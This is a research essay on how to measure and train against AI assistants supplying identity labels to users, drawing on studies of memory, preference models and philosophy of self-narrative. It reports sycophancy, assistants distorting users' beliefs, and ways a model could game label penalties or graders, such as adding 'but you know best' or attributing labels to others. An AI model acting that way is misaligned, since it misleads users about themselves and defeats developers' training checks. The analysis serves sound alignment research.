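*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated conversations between users and assistants with memory, and coded how users reacted when an assistant said or assumed something about them. Users could affirm it, correct it, decline to discuss it or leave it uncorrected, and they most often left it uncorrected. If coders treat silence as acceptance, they will find that users adopt nearly everything. Silence shouldn't count as adoption, because adoption requires users to apply the framing to themselves.

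The total must include the framings that users ignored. Otherwise, an assistant that suggested fifty labels and had two accepted would look very persuasive. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) includes a similar category when it measures the direction of a conversation. It codes each turn as successful steering by ChatGPT, an attempt that the user didn't follow, or no attempt. If a conversation ends straight after a framing, the user has no opportunity to adopt it there, so a study could count only framings followed by at least a few user messages.

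The delayed check should start with an open question, such as "How would you describe yourself at work?" Asking "Do you see yourself as a builder?" supplies the label again. If researchers then show people a list of labels, it should include some that nobody used in the conversation, because some users would say they recognised those too. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, participants said they remembered working on about a quarter of the solutions they had never seen, and on 39% of those about a familiar problem.

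Even an open question measures only what people say. They have internalised a framing only if it also affects how they think or act. For example, someone might turn down a maintenance job because they see themselves as a builder. People who liked the conversation most may also be more likely to answer a follow-up a month later.

### CoTrace

Two existing tools do parts of this measurement. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoTrace, a tool for studying shared work that traces where a task's requirements came from. If someone plans a day in Manhattan with an assistant, the itinerary is the outcome and "include a rest stop after lunch" is a requirement. A reader must be able to check each requirement with a yes or no.

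Language models carry out the analysis in four stages. They first split the conversation into single actions, such as a request or a suggestion, and label each as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. They then extract the requirements and record which action created, revised or deleted each one. In the third stage, they score how much other actions influenced each requirement. A direct action, such as asking for the rest stop, scores 4 or 5. An indirect one scores 1 to 3, for instance a draft itinerary that makes the user realise how tired they would be. The last stage adds up the scores:

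$$C_{p,k}(r) = \sum_{a \text{ by } p \text{ in role } k} s(a, r)$$

$C$ is what speaker $p$ contributed to requirement $r$ in role $k$, such as shaping the goal. It is the sum of the influence scores $s(a, r)$ for each action $a$ that the speaker took in that role. If the user asked for the rest stop outright (5) and the assistant had shaped the request with two earlier hints (2 and 3), the user and the assistant each contributed 5. This equal split depends on the scale that the researchers chose.

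Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 logs of people programming, analysing data, writing and planning with chatbots. The models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. Their share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims, reaching 47% of requirements in data analysis. People mostly set the direction and the models filled in details. With self-narratives, the user may similarly bring the theme and the assistant may make it more definite, but logs of these tasks are not enough to show that.

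The assistant also contributes more when the user leaves more open. In simulations, the assistant created 31% of the requirements when the simulated user behaved normally and 70% when the user was deliberately vague. The job-changer's opening message was a single sentence, so a high model-originated share in that conversation might reflect how little they said. Comparing two assistants fairly would require giving both the same opening messages.

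One of the researchers checked between 167 and 184 items from each part of the analysis and judged 92–97% of them correct. But six of the nine errors in labelling influence credited the wrong speaker. In some cases, CoTrace gave the user most of the credit for stating a broad goal when the assistant had worked out the concrete requirements. The same mistake would hide cases where the assistant supplied the user's framing. The results also depend on which model does the tracing. GPT-5.2 traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant had said, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B traced 77%.

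Ten people also looked at CoTrace's analysis of conversations in which they had planned a trip with a chatbot. They rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the analysis. Their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by 1.8 points. Their ratings of how much the chatbot had shaped the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the net change was a drop of 0.4 points.

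Nine of the ten participants said the analysis had shown them something they hadn't been aware of. One agreed with the final plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another complained that CoTrace had ignored the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's options, which seems a reasonable objection. A user who considers five labels and picks "builder" has done some of the work, though the label came from the assistant. The scores on the screen may also have swayed the participants, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

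Kim and colleagues' CoTrace tracks only explicit goals and was not built for identity framings. Its instructions exclude advice and anything that doesn't set a binding condition on the result, so it would not record a statement like "You are a builder." Its record of how each requirement began and changed and its separate score for indirect influence would be worth copying, but researchers would have to validate both again on talk about the self.

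### Coding who describes whose mind

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) codes statements about mental states by who makes them and whom they describe. The user and the assistant can each describe their own mind or the other's, which makes four directions. The closest to an assistant's framing of a user is the assistant describing the user's mind, as in "It sounds like you have a great plan already".

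Two trained coders agreed almost perfectly on that direction (Krippendorff's alpha 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the figure comes from only 30 messages. With a language model as a third rater, alpha was 0.85. Yan and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the language model's labels and used it to code 21,840 conversations.

All of these conversations were simulated, with language models playing both the user and the assistant. The results for users depended heavily on which model played them, with the share of user messages that attributed a mind to the assistant ranging from 18% to 53%. The results for assistants are a little more informative, because ordinary assistants also follow instructions from their developers. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic raised the share of its messages that described the user's mind by 11 percentage points. Telling it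 to promote the user's independence raised the share by 6 points, so well-intentioned instructions may also lead an assistant to interpret its users more.

This tool wasn't built for identity framings either. "You're exhausted" counts as an attribution whether the assistant introduced it or the user had just said it. The language model that labeled the messages was given only each message and the one before it, so its labels couldn't account for anything the user said earlier. The codes cover mental states, so "You'd rather build than maintain" would count as a preference, but "You are a builder" might not count at all. The assistant-to-user code could still be a first filter for messages worth tracing.

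### A worked example

Suppose the job-changer and the assistant talk for a whole evening. Coders find ten framings of the user in this invented conversation:

| Framing | Who said it first | Basis in the user's earlier words | User's later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quitter | User | Stated | |
| Just like their father | User | Stated | |
| Good in a crisis | User | Stated | |
| Hopeless with money | User | Stated | |
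| Easily bored | Assistant | Implied by "By month eight I'm always reading the news all day" | |
| A worrier | Assistant | Implied by "I lie awake rewriting emails, every job" | |
| A builder | Assistant | None | "I'm a builder, so a maintenance job would finish me" |
| A people-pleaser | Assistant | None | "I said yes to the weekend shift. That's the people-pleaser in me" |
| Someone who leaves before anyone can be disappointed | Assistant | None | "No, two of them went bust" |
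| Someone finishing an apprenticeship | Assistant | None | Ignored it |

The assistant was first to put six of these into words, but the user's own remarks implied two of the six. If the model-originated share includes only framings that the user neither stated nor implied, it is

$$\text{model-originated share} = \frac{\text{authored framings}}{\text{all framings}} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

The share would be 6/10 by first mention alone. Both figures are worth reporting because the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the coders' judgement of what the user implied.

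The user later adopted two of the four authored framings:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{authored framings the user adopts}}{\text{authored framings}} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

Now suppose that researchers had withheld these four framings from comparable users, who came up with them on their own at a rate of 0.1. Then

$$\text{excess adoption} = \text{rate when heard} - \text{rate when withheld} = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

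The excess equals the model-originated share only by coincidence, because the share describes what was in the conversation, while the excess estimates the framings' effect.

One conversation is far too little data to estimate a rate. If a user adopts two of four framings, that is compatible with a true adoption rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. If 200 people each heard one framing and 50% adopted it, while 10% of 200 others used it without hearing it from the assistant, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 32 to 48 percentage points.

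### Why a causal claim needs the comparison

Even with an adoption rate of 0.5, the assistant may have persuaded the user less than half the time. A likely continuation of a conversation is sometimes what the user was about to say anyway, so the user might have arrived at "builder" without the assistant's help.

More elaborate statistics on the same logs have the same weakness. Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, describes ChatGPT offering her a framing that connected observations she had previously considered separately. She proposes studying such moments with transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps predict another signal's next value, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. She would apply it to a model's internal activity and a person's next reply, but has not yet tested this on data. Transfer entropy could show that one tends to precede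 the other, but a change of subject could cause both.

To compare users who heard the assistant say "builder" with users who didn't, researchers have to assign the word at random, because assistants presumably say it more often to people who sound like builders. They could wait until the assistant drafts a reply containing a new framing, then randomly send the user either that draft or a version with the framing removed. Both groups would then consist of people whose words had led the assistant to the same kind of description.

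Kaneko and colleagues did something like this with simulated users. They had a language model remove only the statements about the user from an assistant's reply, then generated the user's next message in response to the original and edited replies. Removing the statements eliminated most of the reply's effect on that message. When they removed the statements throughout ten consecutive sessions, users newly disclosed 37 of every 1,000 personal attributes, compared with 58 when the replies were unedited. This reduction was about twice what the tests on single replies had predicted.

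An experiment on one reply could therefore underestimate the effect of a framing that the assistant keeps repeating. The framing also has to stay out of later replies and stored notes, or the user is no longer in the withheld group. Kaneko and colleagues studied facts such as income and marital status, and a simulated user who confirmed one was mostly answering truthfully. Users can hardly adopt an income because an assistant suggests it, as they might a framing, so only the study's method applies here.

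If the other group's reply omits the framing, the comparison measures the effect of saying "builder" rather than nothing. If their reply says "drifter" instead, the comparison tests whether the particular label matters. If people adopt "drifter" as readily as others adopt "builder", they are probably accepting whatever label they hear. Researchers would want to choose fairly harmless labels and explain the experiment to all participants afterwards.

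In the example, the excess implies that at least four in five of the adoptions (0.4 out of 0.5) would not have happened without the assistant. The figure could be higher, because hearing a label may put some people off a description they would otherwise have reached themselves. But the calculation can't show whether a particular user, such as the job-changer, would have adopted the framing without the assistant.

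### Questions that lead to the label

Suppose the assistant asks "Would you say you're a builder or a caretaker?" and the user answers "A builder, I suppose". Coders will correctly trace the "builder" framing to the assistant as long as they extract framings from questions as well as statements. Kaneko and colleagues' coding includes questions that ask the user to confirm something and replies that take something for granted, such as "How will you find the next thing to build?", but leaves out open questions.

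The source of a framing is harder to trace if the assistant asks, "What would you call someone who puts things up and leaves once they're standing?" and the user says, "A builder." The word first appears in the user's turn, but the assistant's question prompted it. Researchers who study interviews with child witnesses face a similar problem, because a child's answer is poor evidence if the interviewer's question contained it. The coding scheme in *And Then He Hit Me*, a study of interviews with preschool children, separates prompts that let the child recall what happened from prompts that only ask them to recognise an answer. *A Combination of Outcome and Process Feedback Enhances Performance*, which trained interviewers on simulated children, recommends open questions about a detail the child has already mentioned. By that standard, "What did you enjoy about setting up the booking system?"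 is fine if the user had already mentioned the booking system.

*Preserving the Past* compared children's accounts of a staged event with a recording of it. No recording can show whether a user is a "builder", but researchers can test whether the assistant's question suggested that label. They could show the question and the conversation before it to people who haven't seen the user's answer. If most of them guess "builder", the question supplied the label, and coders should mark the answer as prompted.

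### Framings from earlier chats

If the log starts on the morning of a reply, a framing carried over from an earlier session can look as if it originated with the model in that reply. When a reply begins "Since you thrive on starting things", the user may have said so in March, or the assistant may have guessed it then. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, 38% of the replies from assistants with memory mentioned something about the user that had come up only in an earlier session. Another 7% mentioned something with no basis in anything the assistant could see, compared with 11% of replies from assistants without memory.

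The stored notes can't establish where such a framing began. The simulated assistants had instructions to record only what the user said, but their notes also included things the assistant had introduced and the user hadn't corrected. Coders need the earlier conversations. Without them, they should record the origin as unknown rather than credit whoever voiced the framing first that day.

The logs also leave out the user's life outside the chats, where a sister may have always called them a builder. In an experiment, researchers could ask people to describe themselves before their first conversation, so that a label they already used isn't later attributed to the assistant.

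### Labels that everyone knows

Many people who have never spoken to a chatbot call themselves people-pleasers, introverts or overthinkers. When an assistant supplies one of these labels, the user may have been about to say it a sentence or two later. In principle, the withheld group controls for this, because its members have encountered the same labels in magazines and podcasts.

An average can hide differences between labels. In the worked example, a withheld rate of 0.1 could be the average of 0.25 for "people-pleaser", 0.05 for "builder", 0.02 for leaving before anyone is disappointed and 0.08 for the apprenticeship. If half the people who heard each label adopted it, the excess would be 0.25 for "people-pleaser" and 0.45 for "builder". A study should therefore report each label separately if it has enough participants.

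Where an experiment isn't possible, researchers could count how often other users describe themselves as builders in conversations about changing jobs, before any assistant has suggested it. This is easier than an experiment but gives weaker evidence, since those users may differ from the ones an assistant would call builders.

### Repeating a word without believing it

People pick up words from whoever they are talking to. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. For a given word $t$, the score is

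$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1)$$

where $a^t = 1$ if speaker A's message contains the word and $b^t = 1$ if B's reply does. The score is how much more likely B is to use the word when A has just used it. Across 100 common English nouns, users averaged 0.141, or about 14 percentage points. The averages in two collections of conversations between people were between 0.10 and 0.13.

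Users repeat a chatbot's nouns about as much as they repeat another person's, partly because both parties are discussing the same thing. If the job-changer says "builder" in the message after the assistant does, we would more or less expect that whatever they think of the label. Blevins also found that ChatGPT repeated users' nouns far more than they repeated its nouns (0.442). If coders miss the user's first mention of a word, they could easily credit the assistant with a framing it was only repeating.

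Yan and colleagues point out that people can attribute a mind to an assistant without believing it has one. Their simulations also show that repeated words can be misleading. When they excluded messages that reused words from the description they had given the simulated user, one apparent effect fell from 9.9 percentage points to 0.3.

Coders could grade the user's later statements by how strongly they suggest that the user has adopted the label. "A builder, ha" only repeats the word. "That's true, I am" is agreement, though possibly polite. "I'm a builder, so a maintenance job would finish me" is much better evidence, because the user applies the label to a new decision without a prompt. Even then, the user may be joking or trying the idea out.

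Counting the user's words could also miss people who took on the framing, since Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that someone may absorb a framing and never say it. To find them, researchers might ask participants a month later for a short self-description addressed to a new colleague, and have someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in check whether they describe themselves as builders.

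## Whether training should treat model-originated framings differently

Once researchers can trace an identity framing to the user or the assistant, developers could penalize replies in training when the assistant introduces the framing, or accept such replies only under certain conditions. Ordinary training does neither, because a preference model scores the whole reply regardless of who introduced the framing.

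### What users' ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those that could distort users' value judgements or actions, and the pattern held across subjects.

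When a conversation contained signs that a distortion had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of distortion. Users who had apparently taken on a false belief still gave better ratings than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave much worse ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message Claude drafted is unlikely to be pleased with Claude, but someone who believes something false doesn't know it's false. A mistaken life story is more like the false belief. If the job-changer wrongly concluded that they run from difficulty, they would probably feel they had learned something.

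The ratings are an imprecise measure because each applies to a conversation rather than a single reply, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They also don't isolate identity framings. The result includes conversations about whether an ex-partner is a narcissist, but probably not those in which Claude called someone a builder in passing.

### Choosing the best of 32 replies

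A preference model's scores may not match users' ratings in every respect. To test one, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus graded whether each reply supported disempowerment. If the user had asked the assistant to make a value judgement for them, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but a refusal, a question about the user's own values or a request for consent did not.

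A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, selected the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. The more replies it can choose from, the more its scoring affects the outcome. Suppose half the replies to a prompt are disempowering. If the model's scores don't depend on whether a reply is disempowering, it will select a disempowering one half the time, whether it chooses from two replies or 32. A model that always scores disempowering replies below the others will select one from a set of 32 only if all 32 are disempowering, which would happen about once in four billion prompts if the replies were independent.

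The standard preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Using it to choose among 32 replies did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so it neither amplified nor corrected for the taste for such replies that users' ratings suggest.

The prompts were synthetic and deliberately tempting, so they can't show what happens in ordinary conversations. The grading was also noisy. Opus sometimes gave different grades to two replies with identical advice only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

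This experiment doesn't isolate identity framings any more than the ratings do. A direct test would be cheap: take a few thousand replies, make a copy of each with the sentence "You are a builder" added or removed, and compare the preference model's scores. Even a small difference could matter. Assistants commonly train on a reward combined with a pull towards the original model's behaviour. If replies with and without a label are otherwise alike, the best policy under that arrangement satisfies

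$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $q$ is the share of replies with a label before training, $q'$ is the share afterwards, $\Delta$ is how much higher the labelled replies score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull. If one reply in five had a label and $\Delta$ equalled $\beta$, the share would rise from 20% to 40%. If $\Delta$ were twice $\beta$, it would rise to 65%. The raters who produced that preference might never have given the labels a thought.

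### What developers ask of their models

A written rule against flattery doesn't necessarily prevent it. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, included the aim of maximising users' autonomy. The Decoder, in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, quoted OpenAI's guidance that ChatGPT should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Two months later, *SpecEval* (2025) recounts, an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Model Spec prohibited. OpenAI said afterwards that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which had probably weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

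OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

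The updated Model Spec is fairly explicit about autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may raise things the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will conclude as a decision they have already made. "You are a builder" can work as such a prediction. If the job-changer asks whether to take a maintenance job and the assistant answers that builders hate maintenance, it has skipped the job-changer's own reflection.

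*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, reports that under the new version, models should also distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. They shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference, and when something is unclear or sensitive, they should state their assumption or ask. These rules don't forbid an assistant from opening a cover letter with "Since you thrive on starting things", but they imply that it should be able to tell the user this was its own guess. Neither KIberblick nor Newsroom America reports a rule on how a model should describe a user's character, though the rule about inference would seem to cover some of those descriptions.

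OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who loves being called a builder and is about to turn down a steady job because of it would be a difficult case.

Anthropic took a different approach in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, explaining its reasons at length and keeping firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. In the announcement, it wrote that it wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. The announcement, a short summary of the much longer constitution, lists honesty among Claude's ethical standards but does not single out flattery, manipulation or claims about who the user is.

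According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and to rank possible replies, and both can be used to train later models. A developer that wanted to treat model-originated framings differently could therefore describe a good reply and have a model rank replies against that description, without anyone counting labels. The developer would still have to decide what makes a reply good, and philosophers disagree about that.

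### Authority over one's own story

On one view, people have special authority over their own story, so an assistant that supplies it oversteps even when the story is accurate.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people usually don't find out what they believe or intend by studying themselves. If asked whether they believe it will rain, they look at the sky, and if asked what they intend to do, they make up their minds. Moran contrasts this with a patient in analysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. When she asks herself whether the parent did abandon her, she can't honestly answer yes, and she knows about her anger through evidence, much as her analyst does.

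If this is right, an assistant could give someone an accurate description and still leave them estranged from it. Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler looks at his resolution only as evidence of what he will probably do, it stops restraining him, because whether he gambles tonight is his decision. Someone who says "I'm a builder, so I'll be gone in two years" makes the same mistake by treating a decision about their next job as a forecast.

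But a user can make this mistake without any help. "I'm a quitter, so I'll be gone in two years" is no better for being the user's own idea. Moran's account also applies best to beliefs and intentions. It applies less well to habits such as interrupting people, which the job-changer's colleagues may know more about than the job-changer does. His argument therefore protects the user's right to settle certain questions, which isn't quite the same as a right to be the first to use a word to describe themselves.

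Marya Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) is more directly about life stories. On her view, people make themselves who they are by understanding their experiences as parts of an unfolding life. That seems to give them strong authorship, but Schechtman sets two conditions. People must be able to explain parts of their story when asked, and the story must broadly fit the facts. Chail's belief that he was a trained assassin fails the second condition, although Osler considers the story his own. The first condition suggests a useful check on an authored framing. A job-changer who accepts "builder" but can't say what in their life makes it so has adopted little more than the word.

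Sharma and colleagues apply a related idea to AI training. Citing Carl Rogers, they regard values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", and argue that an assistant that substitutes its own value judgements, even if well-intentioned, risks disempowering the user. They accept some deference, since a person may reasonably rely on someone else's judgement. "Builder" isn't exactly a value, but it suggests what ought to matter to the person. The word "discover" is the weak point in their argument, because people often discover what they value by talking to someone, and Rogers's own patient came to say more of the things he responded to warmly.

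Osler, drawing on the philosopher Eleanor Byrne, describes "narrative deference", in which one person takes authority over another's account of an experience central to their life story. This is a particular worry with assistants because people may defer to a chatbot more readily than to a friend, thinking it impartial and extremely well read. Osler argues that it is neither neutral nor free of prejudice, and that it may nudge people from marginalised groups towards the stories that the wider culture expects of them. Because a popular model has millions of users, its prejudices affect far more people's stories than a friend's do.

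### Truth and benefit

The opposing position is that a framing's worth doesn't depend on who thought of it. A diagnosis of diabetes is judged the same way whether the patient or the doctor suggested it first. On this view, it would be perverse to withhold an accurate and helpful description from someone because they didn't think of it themselves. People often don't notice the things they most need to know about themselves. Someone who always talks over their partner, for example, may need another person to say so.

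This position fits OpenAI's stated aim, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), of optimising responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or time on the site that doesn't help them. It also avoids valuing independence for its own sake, since a person who concludes that they are worthless gains nothing from having reached that conclusion alone.

In practice, though, where a framing comes from is evidence about whether it is true. Let $m$ be the job-changer's opening message. How strongly does $m$ support "builder" over "drifter"?

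$$\frac{P(\text{builder}\mid m)}{P(\text{drifter}\mid m)} = \frac{P(m\mid\text{builder})}{P(m\mid\text{drifter})}\times\frac{P(\text{builder})}{P(\text{drifter})}$$

If builders and drifters are equally likely to write that they have changed jobs three times in four years, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the message gives no reason to favor either label more than before. The user has far more to go on, because they remember how each job ended. Their memory may be biased, but they can base the word "builder" on years of experience, while the assistant has only one sentence. The gap would be smaller after a long conversation, and an assistant that had read ten years of the user's diaries might well notice something the user had missed.

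Benefit is even harder to establish. A false story might help someone through a bad month and lead them into the wrong job a year later. And because so much of a life story is interpretation, a rule that rewards only truth couldn't be applied to many of the framings the model supplies.

### Stories that other people keep

The philosopher Hilde Lindemann questions whether anyone is the sole author of their identity. In *Holding and Letting Go* (2014), she argues that a person's identity consists of stories told by others as well as by that person. She calls this "holding" someone in their identity. For example, a family may hold a woman with dementia in her identity by playing her records and remembering, when she no longer can, that she hates being fussed over.

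People can also hold one another badly. An earlier article by Lindemann is titled *Holding One Another (Well, Wrongly, Clumsily) in a Time of Dementia*. Parents may keep treating a grown daughter as the irresponsible child she was at twelve, and holding her well would mean letting go of that story. In *Damaged Identities, Narrative Repair* (2001), published under the name Hilde Lindemann Nelson, she describes nurses whose colleagues see them as motherly helpers without much expertise. The nurses work together on other stories about what they do, which she calls counterstories, so none of them has to come up with a whole story alone.

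Osler takes a similar view of ordinary conversation. Her sister will confirm that she is bossy, but would doubt her if she claimed to be quiet. Without anyone to confirm or question how they see themselves, people may lose some of their sense of who they are, which Osler thinks is part of why loneliness is so distressing. She also describes relatives who keep bringing up childhood mistakes and partners who quietly discourage any story of independence.

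Digital records can support a person's sense of self or limit it. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's argument that they can help someone with depression hold on to a sense of self that they can't reach at the time. A mood diary might show that earlier episodes had passed. But Osler points out that someone who has recorded years of depression might find it harder to start seeing themselves as happy. An assistant with a memory feature could have both effects, perhaps on the same person.

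This position seems the most realistic of the three, since people don't make their life stories alone. It is also the least helpful to a developer, because all the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "well". The people in Lindemann's examples also have obligations to each other. If the sister wrongly calls Osler bossy, Osler can argue with her about it for decades. The assistant won't be around for that kind of argument, and it shares no past with the job-changer against which either of them could test the word "builder".

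### One true framing and one false one

Suppose two of the job-changer's employers went bankrupt, and the job-changer stayed until the last week both times. Suppose the job-changer left the third job for a better one, after training a replacement. On these facts, "sees things through" is a reasonable description and "quitter" is not. Either description could come from the user or the assistant.

| | The user says it first | The assistant says it first |
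|---|---|---|
| True | "I see things through." | "You stayed to the end both times. You see things through." |
| False | "I'm a quitter." | "You quit when things get difficult." |

If the user says they see things through, then under all three positions, the assistant should agree. Lindemann and Osler give the most interesting reason, that having someone recognise a true story is valuable even though it adds nothing new. Training that rewarded only fresh insight would lose this benefit.

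Strict deference to the user's authority over their own story fails with the user who says "I'm a quitter." A deferential assistant would agree, or at least repeat the word sympathetically, and leave them with a false and discouraging story. The same deference left Chail unchallenged when he needed a challenge. Schechtman's requirement that a story fit the facts avoids this problem, as does Lindemann's idea of a counterstory. The case is easy for anyone who cares mainly about truth, provided the assistant knows about the bankruptcies.

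When the assistant tells the user "You see things through", it supplies a framing of its own and does the user some good. A strict rule against framings that originate with the assistant would forbid this. The assistant could partly achieve the same good by pointing out that two of the firms closed and letting the user draw the conclusion, which is closer to what Sharma and colleagues would want. That might be enough for someone who already half suspected it. A person who is sure they are a quitter could accept both facts and still believe it, and might need somebody to state the conclusion.

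Nobody defends the assistant's claim "You quit when things get difficult", which introduces a falsehood. Agreeing with a user who has already called themselves a quitter would instead strengthen an existing one. Which does more damage depends on the person. The job-changer knows about the bankruptcies and may simply laugh, while a user who has called themselves a quitter for years may take the agreement as final confirmation.

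Using origin as a proxy for harm would get two of these four cases wrong, because it would allow the user's false framing and block the assistant's true one. Origin is more useful for deciding how much support a claim needs. The assistant could then say "You see things through" because it has two good reasons for it, but could not say "You are a builder" based on one sentence.

### A penalty on new labels

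The simplest rule would subtract points for every identity framing that the assistant introduces without a request:

$$\text{reward} = H - \lambda A$$

$H$ is the preference model's ordinary score, $A$ is the number of unrequested new framings, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. In the earlier equation, the penalty reduces the advantage $\Delta$ of labelled replies, and a penalty equal to $\Delta$ would cancel it. A developer that had measured how much its preference model overrates labels could therefore use a small penalty to remove only that bias.

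A larger penalty would have side effects. Suppose the job-changer has explained how the jobs ended and then writes "I'm a quitter". With invented scores and a penalty of 1, three replies might compare as follows:

| Reply | Ordinary score | New framings | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's hard, feeling like a quitter." | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| "Two of those companies closed, and you stayed to the end. You see things through." | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
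| "What would you call someone who stays until the company closes?" | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |

The correction had the highest score before the penalty, but with the penalty, the sympathetic echo scores higher than the correction. An assistant trained this way would learn to leave users' false self-descriptions uncorrected. This is the most worrying failure because assistants already often agree with users when they shouldn't.

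The question now scores highest. Here it does no harm, and a good therapist might ask it. But "What would you call someone who leaves whenever it gets difficult?" would score just as well, even though it suggests the false label. Developers could attribute labels prompted this way to the assistant, but too strict a rule would discourage ordinary good questions, which also tend to have predictable answers.

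A model could avoid the penalty in less obvious ways. It could give the user a role without describing them, as in "Those companies needed someone to build them", or attribute the label to other people, as in "Most people would call that a builder." If the count restarts with each conversation, a label from an old chat would go unpenalized when it reappeared as a stored note. Training would make all of these more common because they would score well.

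### Labels under conditions

A developer could instead accept a new framing if the user asked for it, or if the assistant offers it tentatively, bases it on evidence from the conversation, or presents it with alternatives. A rule might require one of these conditions or all four, though each could have its own problems.

The most natural condition for allowing a model-originated framing is that the user asked for it. This respects the user's authority in an obvious sense, but the people most at risk are often the ones asking. In the conversations where Claude might have distorted someone's value judgements, Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all the users explicitly asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong". A rule that allowed any framing on request would allow most of the framings in those conversations. An assistant could also learn to invite requests with questions few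 people would say no to, such as "Would you like to know what I think this says about you?"

Tentative wording is even easier to fake. Sharma and colleagues' grader rated the same advice as more respectful of the user when it came with "but you know best". If a grader like that supplied the reward, an assistant would learn to add the phrase and change nothing else. Users would presumably stop noticing "I wonder whether" once every reply contained it. Tentativeness does some good if it reflects real uncertainty, so a better test is whether the assistant drops the idea when the user says no. Graders would have to score the rest of the conversation, including whether the assistant uses the label again twenty messages later.

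Evidence is the most valuable of the four conditions because it gives the user something specific to dispute. The job-changer can check "You stayed until the last week both times" against memory. But evidence can be selective. Everyone has built something, so an assistant that had settled on "builder" could always find support for it. A grader should therefore ask whether the evidence favours this label over a rival, as in the comparison of builders and drifters, and what the reply left out. An assistant that mentioned the booking system but ignored the two years of maintenance work the user had enjoyed would fail, however many facts it cited.

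Offering alternatives would discourage users from treating the first label they hear as the answer. But in "Are you a builder, an explorer or a late bloomer?" every option is flattering, and the user who picks one may feel they have found it for themselves. A developer could require that at least one alternative not be about the user's character. For example, the job-changer may have had three bad employers in a row, or may live in a town where firms keep closing. Such explanations are often correct, but assistants that talk about who people are will tend to leave them out.

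A reply that meets all the conditions would be quite good. If a user asks "What does this say about me?", the assistant might answer, "Not much on its own, since two of the companies closed. You did train your replacement at the third. Maybe you like to leave things in order, or maybe you felt bad about going. Does either sound right?" Some users would find this modest answer disappointing, so a preference model might well score it lower than "You are a builder."

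It would also be unreasonable to apply all these conditions to every passing remark. For example, an assistant can safely say "You're very organised" to someone who has sent a tidy spreadsheet. Anthropic's general objection to rigid rules, that models can apply them badly in unforeseen situations, has some force here. The conditions probably work better as guidance for a model that ranks replies, with stricter standards when the user is unsure of themselves or about to act on the answer. The drawback is that nobody can predict exactly what the assistant will do, and outsiders can't easily check whether it followed the guidance.

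### A reward for later endorsement

If the trouble with ratings is that users give them too early, a developer could ask users six months later whether a framing still seems right, and reward the replies that introduced the framings they stand by. This appears to give users the final word without penalising a helpful framing for coming from the assistant.

A delay would work in some cases. Six months later, Small and Brooks would both have rejected what ChatGPT had told them. Sharma and colleagues found that users often regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, so a delay should also help with bad advice about what to do.

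False beliefs are different, because most users who showed signs of adopting one and acting on it expressed continued belief and no regret. Sharma and colleagues could see only what users wrote in the same conversation, and some may have changed their minds later. Still, a person who has ended a relationship because of a belief has a strong reason to keep believing it. A reward for later endorsement could be highest for the framings users believed most firmly, including harmful ones.

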